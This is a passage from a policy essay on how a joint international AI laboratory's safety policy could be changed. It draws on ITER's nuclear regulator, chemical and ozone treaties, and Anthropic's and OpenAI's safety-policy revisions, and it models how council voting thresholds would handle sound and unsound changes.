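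Several of these problems made each other worse. Thicker shielding would protect workers better, but the slab would have to carry the extra weight, even in an earthquake. ITER could not show that the slab was strong enough until it knew how heavy the shielding would be. ASN had let ITER pour this part of the slab in 2014 on condition that it prove the loads were acceptable before installing the equipment, but in 2022 ITER still could not prove this.

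ASN urged ITER to avoid any hard-to-reverse action on the faulty sections. It also recommended a thorough design review with outside experts before ITER applied again.

### Four years at the hold point

ITER's first reaction was optimistic. Perrier described the letter as a request for further clarification, hoped to provide the main answers by mid-2022, and wrote that the refusal had not yet affected the schedule. The hold point covered welding, so ITER could still lower the first section into the assembly pit. Physics Today's *Further delays at ITER are certain, but their duration isn't clear* (2022) was less optimistic.

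By November ITER had also found cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shields that surround the vessel. World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak* reports that Pietro Barabaschi, the new Director-General, said the section already in the pit would have to come out again. ITER had planned to correct the section's dimensions in the pit, but the cracked pipes made that impossible.

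The delay caused by the refusal is hard to estimate. The second section was months from being ready for welding, and both needed repairs anyway. ITER Organization's *2023 ITER Annual Report* shows that when ITER's Council accepted that the old schedule was no longer workable, it blamed the pandemic, late components, assembly problems and poor quality. The Council did not mention the regulator. The refusal may have saved time, because repairing the two sections after welding them together would have been harder.

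NucNet reports that the Council received a new plan in June 2024, under which the first fusion experiments with deuterium, a form of hydrogen, would begin in 2035. In November the Council supported the plan's overall approach. ITER would start with less dangerous experiments and use what it learned to make the safety case for the next phase. It would no longer try to prove at the outset that the machine would be safe for its whole life. Barabaschi (2025) counts the recovery of the regulator's trust among the project's successful reforms.

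ITER finished repairing the thermal shields in July 2026 and the vessel sections in early September, and is now preparing to weld, according to ITER Organization's *A summer of substantial progress* (2026). It still needs permission from ASNR, which expected a new application in 2026 and does not appear to have released the hold point. ASNR's inspectors also found in 2025 that ITER was not paying enough attention to the effects of its many technical changes.

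### When the regulator loosened a rule

ASNR has also relaxed a requirement at ITER's request. French law had classed the vacuum vessel as nuclear pressure equipment, a category that comes from ordinary nuclear reactors, where pressure is the main strain on the vessel. In ITER's vessel, magnetic forces matter far more than pressure. ITER asked for an exemption in March 2025, and ASNR granted it 13 months later, after a review by its own experts and a two-week public consultation.

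This is a loosening by the mechanical definition, since it exempts the vessel from rules that used to apply. But ASNR's *Décision nº 2026-DC-042 de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection* (2026) attaches conditions. ITER has 12 months to list the safety requirements it will apply to the vessel instead, and an approved outside body must inspect the manufacturing and welding that those requirements cover.

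ITER's Council welcomed the decision because it would save time and money, according to ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026). The exemption did not need the Council's approval. In this case the technical argument was strong and the members were pleased, but a member that had thought the change reckless could only have complained.

### A host-state regulator for an AI laboratory

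ITER's use of an outside regulator is a third option besides council approval and management discretion. Its great advantage is that the regulator does not need the project to succeed. The governments in ITER's Council have paid for the machine and supply most of its parts. If they had voted on the faulty vessel sections, they would have been judging goods that one of their own members had delivered. Governments whose companies are waiting for an AI model have a similar conflict of interest. An outside regulator could also carry out the inspections that the American nuclear rules depend on.

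The disadvantage is that one member's officials have power over everybody else. Six of ITER's members together pay more than half the construction cost and have no vote at ASNR. They can accept this partly because a radiation accident would first harm people living near the site, so France has the best claim to set the rules. A host country's claim is much weaker for AI, because if somebody stole a dangerous model from the invented laboratory, the other eleven countries might suffer as much as the host.

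The host may also want looser rules than its partners do. Euratom can veto the Council's safety decisions, but the European Commission's decision on ITER also mentions Euratom's "special responsibilities" for getting the project built on time, and the two roles could conflict. The French president chose the head of ASNR, and ASNR only advises when the government changes the boundary of ITER's nuclear site by decree (ASNR, 2026). None of this stopped ASN from refusing in 2022, but ASN had many other installations to supervise and long experience of nuclear law. A new AI regulator might have only the joint laboratory to oversee, and might answer to a minister who wants the laboratory's jobs, or its models for the army.

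A host country could abuse strict rules too, for example by holding up a release until the other members gave way on the budget. The treaty could make this harder by entitling those members to the regulator's full reasons and evidence. The treaty could also treat the host's law as a minimum, so that the regulator could stop a model or demand more protection, but the laboratory's safety policy would stay in force if the host relaxed its law.

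The authorities of two states supervise CERN together, which suggests another way to spread the power. Regulators from two or three member states could form a joint inspectorate for an AI laboratory, and each could halt a release. The member states would have to agree in advance on how to lift a halt when the inspectors disagreed, or a single country could block a release indefinitely.

Any of these regulators would have to work much faster than ASN, which had a year to consider ITER's application. Few countries yet have an AI authority with comparable powers or staff. The hold point would be easier to copy. ASN chose it more than eight years before refusing to release it, and the hold point stopped the irreversible weld while letting other assembly work continue. An AI laboratory's obvious hold point is just before it publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

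## The cases compared, and a tiered approval rule tested on past changes

The table compares the cases on five points. "Determinations" here covers any finding that a rule applies to a particular model, plant or chemical.

| Case | Who proposes a change | Who approves it | Is loosening harder than tightening? | How long it takes | Who controls tests and determinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, after consulting the Trust | No | No fixed period | Chief executive and the officer; outside reviewers comment on some reports |
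| OpenAI | Not specified since 2025 | Chief executive; the board can reverse the decision | No | No fixed period | Chief executive, on the advisory group's recommendation |
| California, New York, Illinois | Company | Company | No | Immediate; explanation within 30 days | Company; yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Company | Company | Partly, because the framework must stay "state-of-the-art" | Immediate; notice to the AI Office within five business days | Company; the Commission can demand access |
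| EU compute threshold | Commission | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | No | Three to six months | Commission |
| Chemical weapons schedules | Any member state | All members by silence, or two-thirds after an objection | No | About a year; 600 days for the Novichok agents | States and chemical laboratories |
| Ozone limits | Any member state | Two-thirds, with majorities of both developing and developed countries | No, but any country may stay stricter | About a year | Governments, after expert assessments |
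| American nuclear plants | Operator | Operator for small changes, the NRC for the rest | Yes | Immediate, or as long as a licence amendment takes | Operator, with methods the NRC accepts |
| CERN | CERN's safety unit | Director-General | No | No fixed period | CERN; French and Swiss authorities check |
| ITER | ITER | French regulator, within French law | Yes, in practice | 13 months for one exemption | French regulator |

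Governments do not vote on individual test results in any of these cases. Even where they control the text, as with the chemical schedules, they leave its application to inspectors and laboratories. The companies' arrangements are weakest in how they apply their rules to test results. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its advisory group, which leaves the company free to skip the review.

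Few of these bodies make loosening harder than tightening, although that is the obvious compromise. The two clear examples are both nuclear. The two treaties, by contrast, use the same procedure in both directions, probably because a treaty binds the governments themselves. Stricter ozone limits cost their industries money, so governments wanted protection against tightening as well as loosening. A joint laboratory's policy would bind only the laboratory. Tightening it might keep a member government from getting a model it was waiting for, but usually only for a time. Different rules for the two directions therefore suit a laboratory better than a treaty.

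Having more voters does not necessarily make a decision slower. The French regulator alone took 13 months to grant ITER's exemption, and the more than 190 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took about as long to agree on the Novichok agents. In both cases, much of the time was spent on evaluation and consultation. A council of twelve could decide fairly quickly if its treaty set short deadlines.

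ITER is the exception to the usual pattern, in which the members who pay also decide. Six of its seven members help fund the project but have no vote at the regulator that can stop it.

### Reasons to lock the policy

A lock is any rule that prevents management from loosening the policy without the governments' consent. One reason for a lock is the pressure on managers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price in the week before the company announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI acknowledged that its own pause in September 2026 put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

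Both companies accepted these costs, so commercial pressure does not always decide the outcome. But Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before having to meet it, and OpenAI wrote the safeguards for Astra while its release was pending. A joint laboratory would have no share price, but its director would still have to show results to finance ministers.

The second reason is credibility. Mowshowitz argues that people relied on Anthropic's old promises, and notes that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated dropping them, was not at the company when it made them. Any laboratory's staff will change, so governments that give a joint laboratory money, computers and staff, and perhaps give up their own projects, need a promise that will outlast the current director. Under a nine-vote rule, each government knows that at least eight others must agree before anyone can weaken the policy.

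Accountability is the third. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as saying that whether to let AI improve itself must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that third parties would ideally decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. These statements commit the companies to little, because they concern rules for the whole industry that do not exist yet. Still, both companies accept that developers should not be the final judges of their own safety. Voters can remove a minister but not a laboratory director. But accountability also requires somebody to pay attention, as the NRC's late reviews of operators' reports showed.

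### Reasons to keep it flexible

The strongest objection to a lock is that the science is immature. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be necessary. It also found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid. A vote by twelve governments will not make rules last if the models' developers cannot write lasting ones.

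Thresholds can also become obsolete before anybody notices. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions of Anthropic's listing prospectus. In October, the company warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration in its research only afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. If a laboratory learns of a danger late, every week a council spends on a new safeguard adds to the delay.

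A government can also engage in hold-out bargaining, withholding its vote to extract something unrelated. Suppose a change is worth €10 million to each of twelve governments. Under unanimity, the last one to agree can demand a contract worth far more than €10 million, because the other eleven would lose €110 million without its vote. If nine votes are enough, management can turn to another government, and a hold-out has no leverage unless three others join it.

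Immature tests are a reason to let experts replace tests, and late discoveries are a reason to let management tighten the rules quickly, but neither is a reason to let management remove a safeguard alone. The two sets of arguments conflict mainly over thresholds that have become too strict, because the people who best know when a threshold is too strict are also under pressure to release the model.

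### Governments that want looser rules

A lock relies on governments being more careful than management, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* gives a reason to doubt that they will be. On 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect, the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until the end of the week to relax its usage policies. Anthropic said that those policies did not allow domestic surveillance or autonomous lethal activities. In this dispute, the government wanted fewer restrictions than the company did. The usage policies are separate from the safety policy, and the article does not claim that the ultimatum caused the safety policy's revision.

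In a joint laboratory, a defence ministry with the same wish would have a vote and a respectable argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for slower development but also insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. A minister could use that second point to dismiss the call for slower development.

A supermajority rule gives some protection while such governments are a minority. If nine of the twelve want military models quickly, the rule would not stop them, and management may be the more cautious party. Only a body outside the council could then block the change, such as a regulator with the power that France has over ITER. A published independent opinion is weaker, but the nine governments would at least have to overrule the experts openly.

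### What veto-player theory predicts

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a general theory of such rules in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. The theory predicts that policies become harder to change as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move further apart.

Suppose each of the twelve governments has a preferred level of strictness, from 1 for the most relaxed to 12 for the strictest, and votes for any proposal closer to that level than the current policy is. Under unanimity, a policy anywhere between 1 and 12 cannot be changed, because at least one government will oppose a move in either direction. If nine votes are enough, only policies between 4 and 9 cannot be changed. With a simple majority of seven votes, only those between 6 and 7 cannot.

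Now suppose the policy stands at 7 when scientists discover a new danger, and every government's preferred level rises by 5. The preferences now run from 6 to 17. Under unanimity the policy still cannot change, because the most relaxed government prefers 6 and will reject anything stricter than 7. With nine votes, the council could adopt any level below 11. But whoever writes the proposal can choose within that range, and a reluctant management could propose 7.5. Governments and the scientific committee therefore need the right to make their own proposals, a right that the staff of the chemical weapons organisation lacked in 2018.

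Tsebelis also argues that officials and judges have more freedom to interpret rules when lawmakers are too divided to overrule them. In a joint laboratory, making the text harder to amend therefore gives more power to whoever makes determinations under it. If the council needs nine votes to correct a generous reading of a test result, most such readings will stand.

The theory concerns how stable a policy is, and a stable policy may be good or bad. Comparing voting rules also requires knowing how often each rule passes changes that should pass and how often it passes changes that should not.

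### The arithmetic of twelve votes

Suppose a change is sound and each of the twelve governments independently approves it with probability 0.9. The chance that all twelve approve is 0.9¹², or about 28%. A two-thirds majority needs eight votes, so the change fails only if at least five governments reject it, which happens less than 1% of the time.

Each government might approve an unsound change with probability 0.3 if the flaws are fairly visible, or 0.5 if management presents the change well and the evidence is hard to read.

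| Votes needed | Sound change (0.9) | Visibly unsound change (0.3) | Persuasive but unsound change (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 28% | Under 0.001% | 0.02% |
| 9 | 97% | 0.2% | 7% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 0.9% | 19% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 4% | 39% |

Requiring unanimity almost never lets a bad change through, but it also stops most sound ones. Anthropic revised its policy eight times in under three years. If all eight revisions had been sound, a council that required unanimity would have passed about two. Requiring nine votes looks like a reasonable compromise, since it passes nearly all sound changes and stops about 93% of persuasive bad ones.

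That 93% depends on each change getting only one vote. If management may resubmit a rejected change and the governments judge it afresh each time, a 7% chance of approval in one vote becomes a 53% chance over ten votes. Governments would remember the earlier debate, but ministers change and governments lose patience. A treaty could bar management from resubmitting a rejected loosening without new evidence.

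The assumption of independence is even more important, and less realistic. Governments share intelligence, read the same reports and follow their allies. Suppose that all twelve follow the same source and vote as one half the time, and judge independently otherwise, with each government as likely to approve as before. If nine votes are required, a sound change now passes 94% of the time instead of 97%, but a visibly unsound change passes 15% of the time instead of 0.2%. Requiring unanimity also lets the unsound change through 15% of the time, because all twelve governments approve it when the source they share is wrong.

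A higher voting requirement is therefore a poor substitute for separate evidence. If every government relies on management's summary, twelve votes give little more protection than one. A single independent opinion is better, but every government can end up relying on that instead. It would be safer to ask a second team to look for flaws in the first team's argument, as Ord and his colleagues recommended after the dispute over CERN's collider.

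The power of a group of allies also depends on how many votes a change needs. Four governments that always vote together can block any change that needs nine votes. If a change needs only eight, the other eight governments can pass it without them.

### A tiered rule

The following rule combines elements from the cases and is meant to be tested against the record. None of the works cited here proposes it, and its numbers are illustrative.

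1. Management may tighten the policy at once and must tell the council within two days.
2. The scientific committee approves new test methods, after management has run the old and new tests on the same models.
3. Loosening a capability threshold or a required safeguard needs nine of the council's twelve votes. Independent specialists must publish an opinion before the vote.
4. Outside reviewers check every determination that a model is below a threshold. Unless they agree with it, the laboratory treats the model as above the threshold.
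5. The director may grant an exception in an emergency. It ends after 30 days unless nine governments vote to renew it.

The rule uses the mechanical definition of loosening, which does not depend on whether a change increases risk. The scientific committee decides whether a change meets this definition, and unclear cases go to the council.

A treaty could set the same conditions for outside reviewers as Anthropic's policy does. Reviewers must have experience of how tests for dangerous capabilities can give misleading results, have no financial interest in the laboratory, and have reputations that do not depend entirely on being hired again.

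### Eight changes under the rule

| Change | Who would decide | How clear is the classification? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: case-by-case argument replaces fixed tests | Scientific committee | Hard, because the board also loses its approval of tests |
| OpenAI, April 2025: persuasion leaves the framework | Council | Clear |
| Anthropic, May 2025: security standard excludes more insiders | Council | Clear |
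| Anthropic, February 2026: promise to pause becomes conditional on competitors | Council | Clear for the promise, harder for the package |
| Anthropic, May 2026: new threshold for novel weapons | Council | Hard, because it is wider in one way and narrower in another |
| Anthropic, July 2026: extra comparison in the research threshold | Council | Clear, though Anthropic presented it as a correction |
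| OpenAI, August 2026: stricter isolation and monitoring | Management | Clear until the restrictions end |
| OpenAI, September 2026: first safeguards for a Critical cyber model | Council | Clear, but only because they replace a halt |

Governments would have voted on six of the eight changes. The eight are among the most disputed changes the two companies made, so the share is a poor guide to a council's ordinary workload. Smaller revisions, such as Anthropic's decision to let its Trust approve outside reviewers, would mostly have needed no vote.

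The rule works best on the insider footnote of May 2025, a visible change on a partly political question. The stricter wording would have stayed in force until the vote, so management would have had to tell the council whether the laboratory could meet it.

OpenAI's decision on persuasion would also have benefited from a vote, because informed people disagreed about it. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it would address the risk by restricting use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying and watching for violations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but does not think this excuses the company. A council would have had to decide whether usage rules, which OpenAI can change separately, were an adequate replacement for a tracked category. It might have agreed with OpenAI, but it would have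 had an independent opinion to read first.

The May 2026 change is the hardest to classify. Anthropic extended its threshold to somewhat less destructive weapons, but a model now crosses it only if it can replace a leading specialist. Because some models could cross only the old threshold, the change counts as a loosening and goes to the council, even if it made the policy safer overall. The independent opinion would probably be more useful here than the vote, since it could include an estimate of how many realistic models would cross only the old threshold and how many only the new one.

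The July change to the research threshold would also have gone to the council, but the rule on determinations would have mattered more. Zinner reports that METR used Anthropic's private figures to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of double. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

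Because opinion was so divided, METR could hardly have confirmed that Anthropic was below the threshold, so the tiered rule would have required a laboratory in this position to act as though it had crossed it. This seems right if the consequence is an outside review, which imposes little burden, but it is much harder to defend if the consequence is a halt to training based on a finding that most of the experts doubted. The treaty could therefore require stronger evidence before a determination triggers the most burdensome safeguards.

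Anthropic's November determination is also hard to check from outside because it rested on expected models. Zinner points out that the company has not said publicly which models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them. Outside reviewers can check such a finding only if they see the forecasts, so their right of access would have to cover plans as well as test results.

For Astra, the rule would have required a council vote before development could resume in full, so management would have had to submit draft safeguards months earlier to avoid a long halt.

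A ninth case may soon follow. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic is considering updating its policy to keep humans in control of model development. If the update only prohibits certain kinds of automation, a joint laboratory's management could adopt it immediately. If it also relaxes an existing limit, as the Astra safeguards did, the council would have to vote on that part.

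### Where the rule fails

**Testing commitments.** The rule covers thresholds, safeguards and test methods, but not how often models are tested, which Anthropic changed in 2024 from every three months to every six. Less frequent testing can be as dangerous as a weaker safeguard, because a model may cross a threshold between tests. But Anthropic argued that frequent tests had crowded out thorough ones, and whether they had is a scientific question. The scientific committee could decide such changes within limits that the council sets, such as a maximum of six months between tests.

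In version 3.0, Anthropic ended its promise to pause and introduced new risk reports, which most governments would have welcomed. If a council has to accept or reject the whole package, management can use the popular part to get the unpopular part approved. Under the tiered rule, management could introduce the reports at once, and the council would vote only on ending the promise.

Splitting every package would also cause problems, because some packages are compromises. In 2007 the members of the ozone treaty combined deeper cuts with a later baseline, which many developing countries wanted. Either part might have failed on its own. The council could therefore vote on the parts of a package separately unless nine governments prefer to keep them together.

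**Exceptions that cannot expire.** A 30-day limit works for a vaccine institute's access to a less restricted model, because the laboratory can withdraw that access, but it does not work for publishing a model's weights, which cannot be undone. OpenAI's clause on rival releases raises the same problem. Fortune reported in 2025 that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. A director with that power could make an irreversible decision on the first day of a temporary exception. Emergency exceptions should therefore cover only steps that the laboratory can reverse.

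**Tightening against a member.** Management could bar certain countries' staff from working with model weights and describe this as better security, and the change would count as a tightening under the mechanical definition. But it would also take away part of what those countries' governments had paid for. A government should be able to demand a vote on any tightening that restricts its staff or access, although in an emergency the restriction could apply until the council meets.

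The most serious weakness is that safeguards are easy to add and hard to remove. If governments approved sound proposals to loosen safeguards as readily as other sound changes, the nine-vote rule would pass 97% of them. But no minister wants to have voted to remove a safeguard shortly before an accident. If this fear lowers each government's probability of approval from 0.9 to 0.7, the council passes only 49% of these proposals. In a laboratory where two safeguards become useless each year, about one of them would stay in place. The NRC's experience before 1999 suggests that staff would then begin to decide for themselves which requirements to ignore.

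The ratchet could also discourage caution. After the breach at Hugging Face, OpenAI immediately paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could run code or reach the internet. It then reviewed the paused work piece by piece and let some of it resume. Its managers might have hesitated to impose these restrictions if they had needed nine governments' votes to lift each one. Similarly, The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen its 14-day waiting period over time, but the company might be less willing to do so if it needed nine votes to shorten it again.

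One remedy is to treat the council-approved text as a minimum. Management could add protections above it and later withdraw them without a vote, as long as it reported both steps. Only a change to the minimum would need nine votes. Management could still tighten protections quickly, but the extra protections would be less reliable, since a director could announce one in a crisis and quietly drop it once people had stopped paying attention. A notice period of, say, 14 days before any withdrawal would give the council time to make the protection permanent.

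That does not help when the minimum is out of date, so the council could use a non-objection procedure for those cases. If the scientific committee found that a requirement no longer reduced risk, the requirement would lapse after 30 days unless four governments objected. Governments would have to object openly, and a minister who preferred not to sign anything could stay silent.
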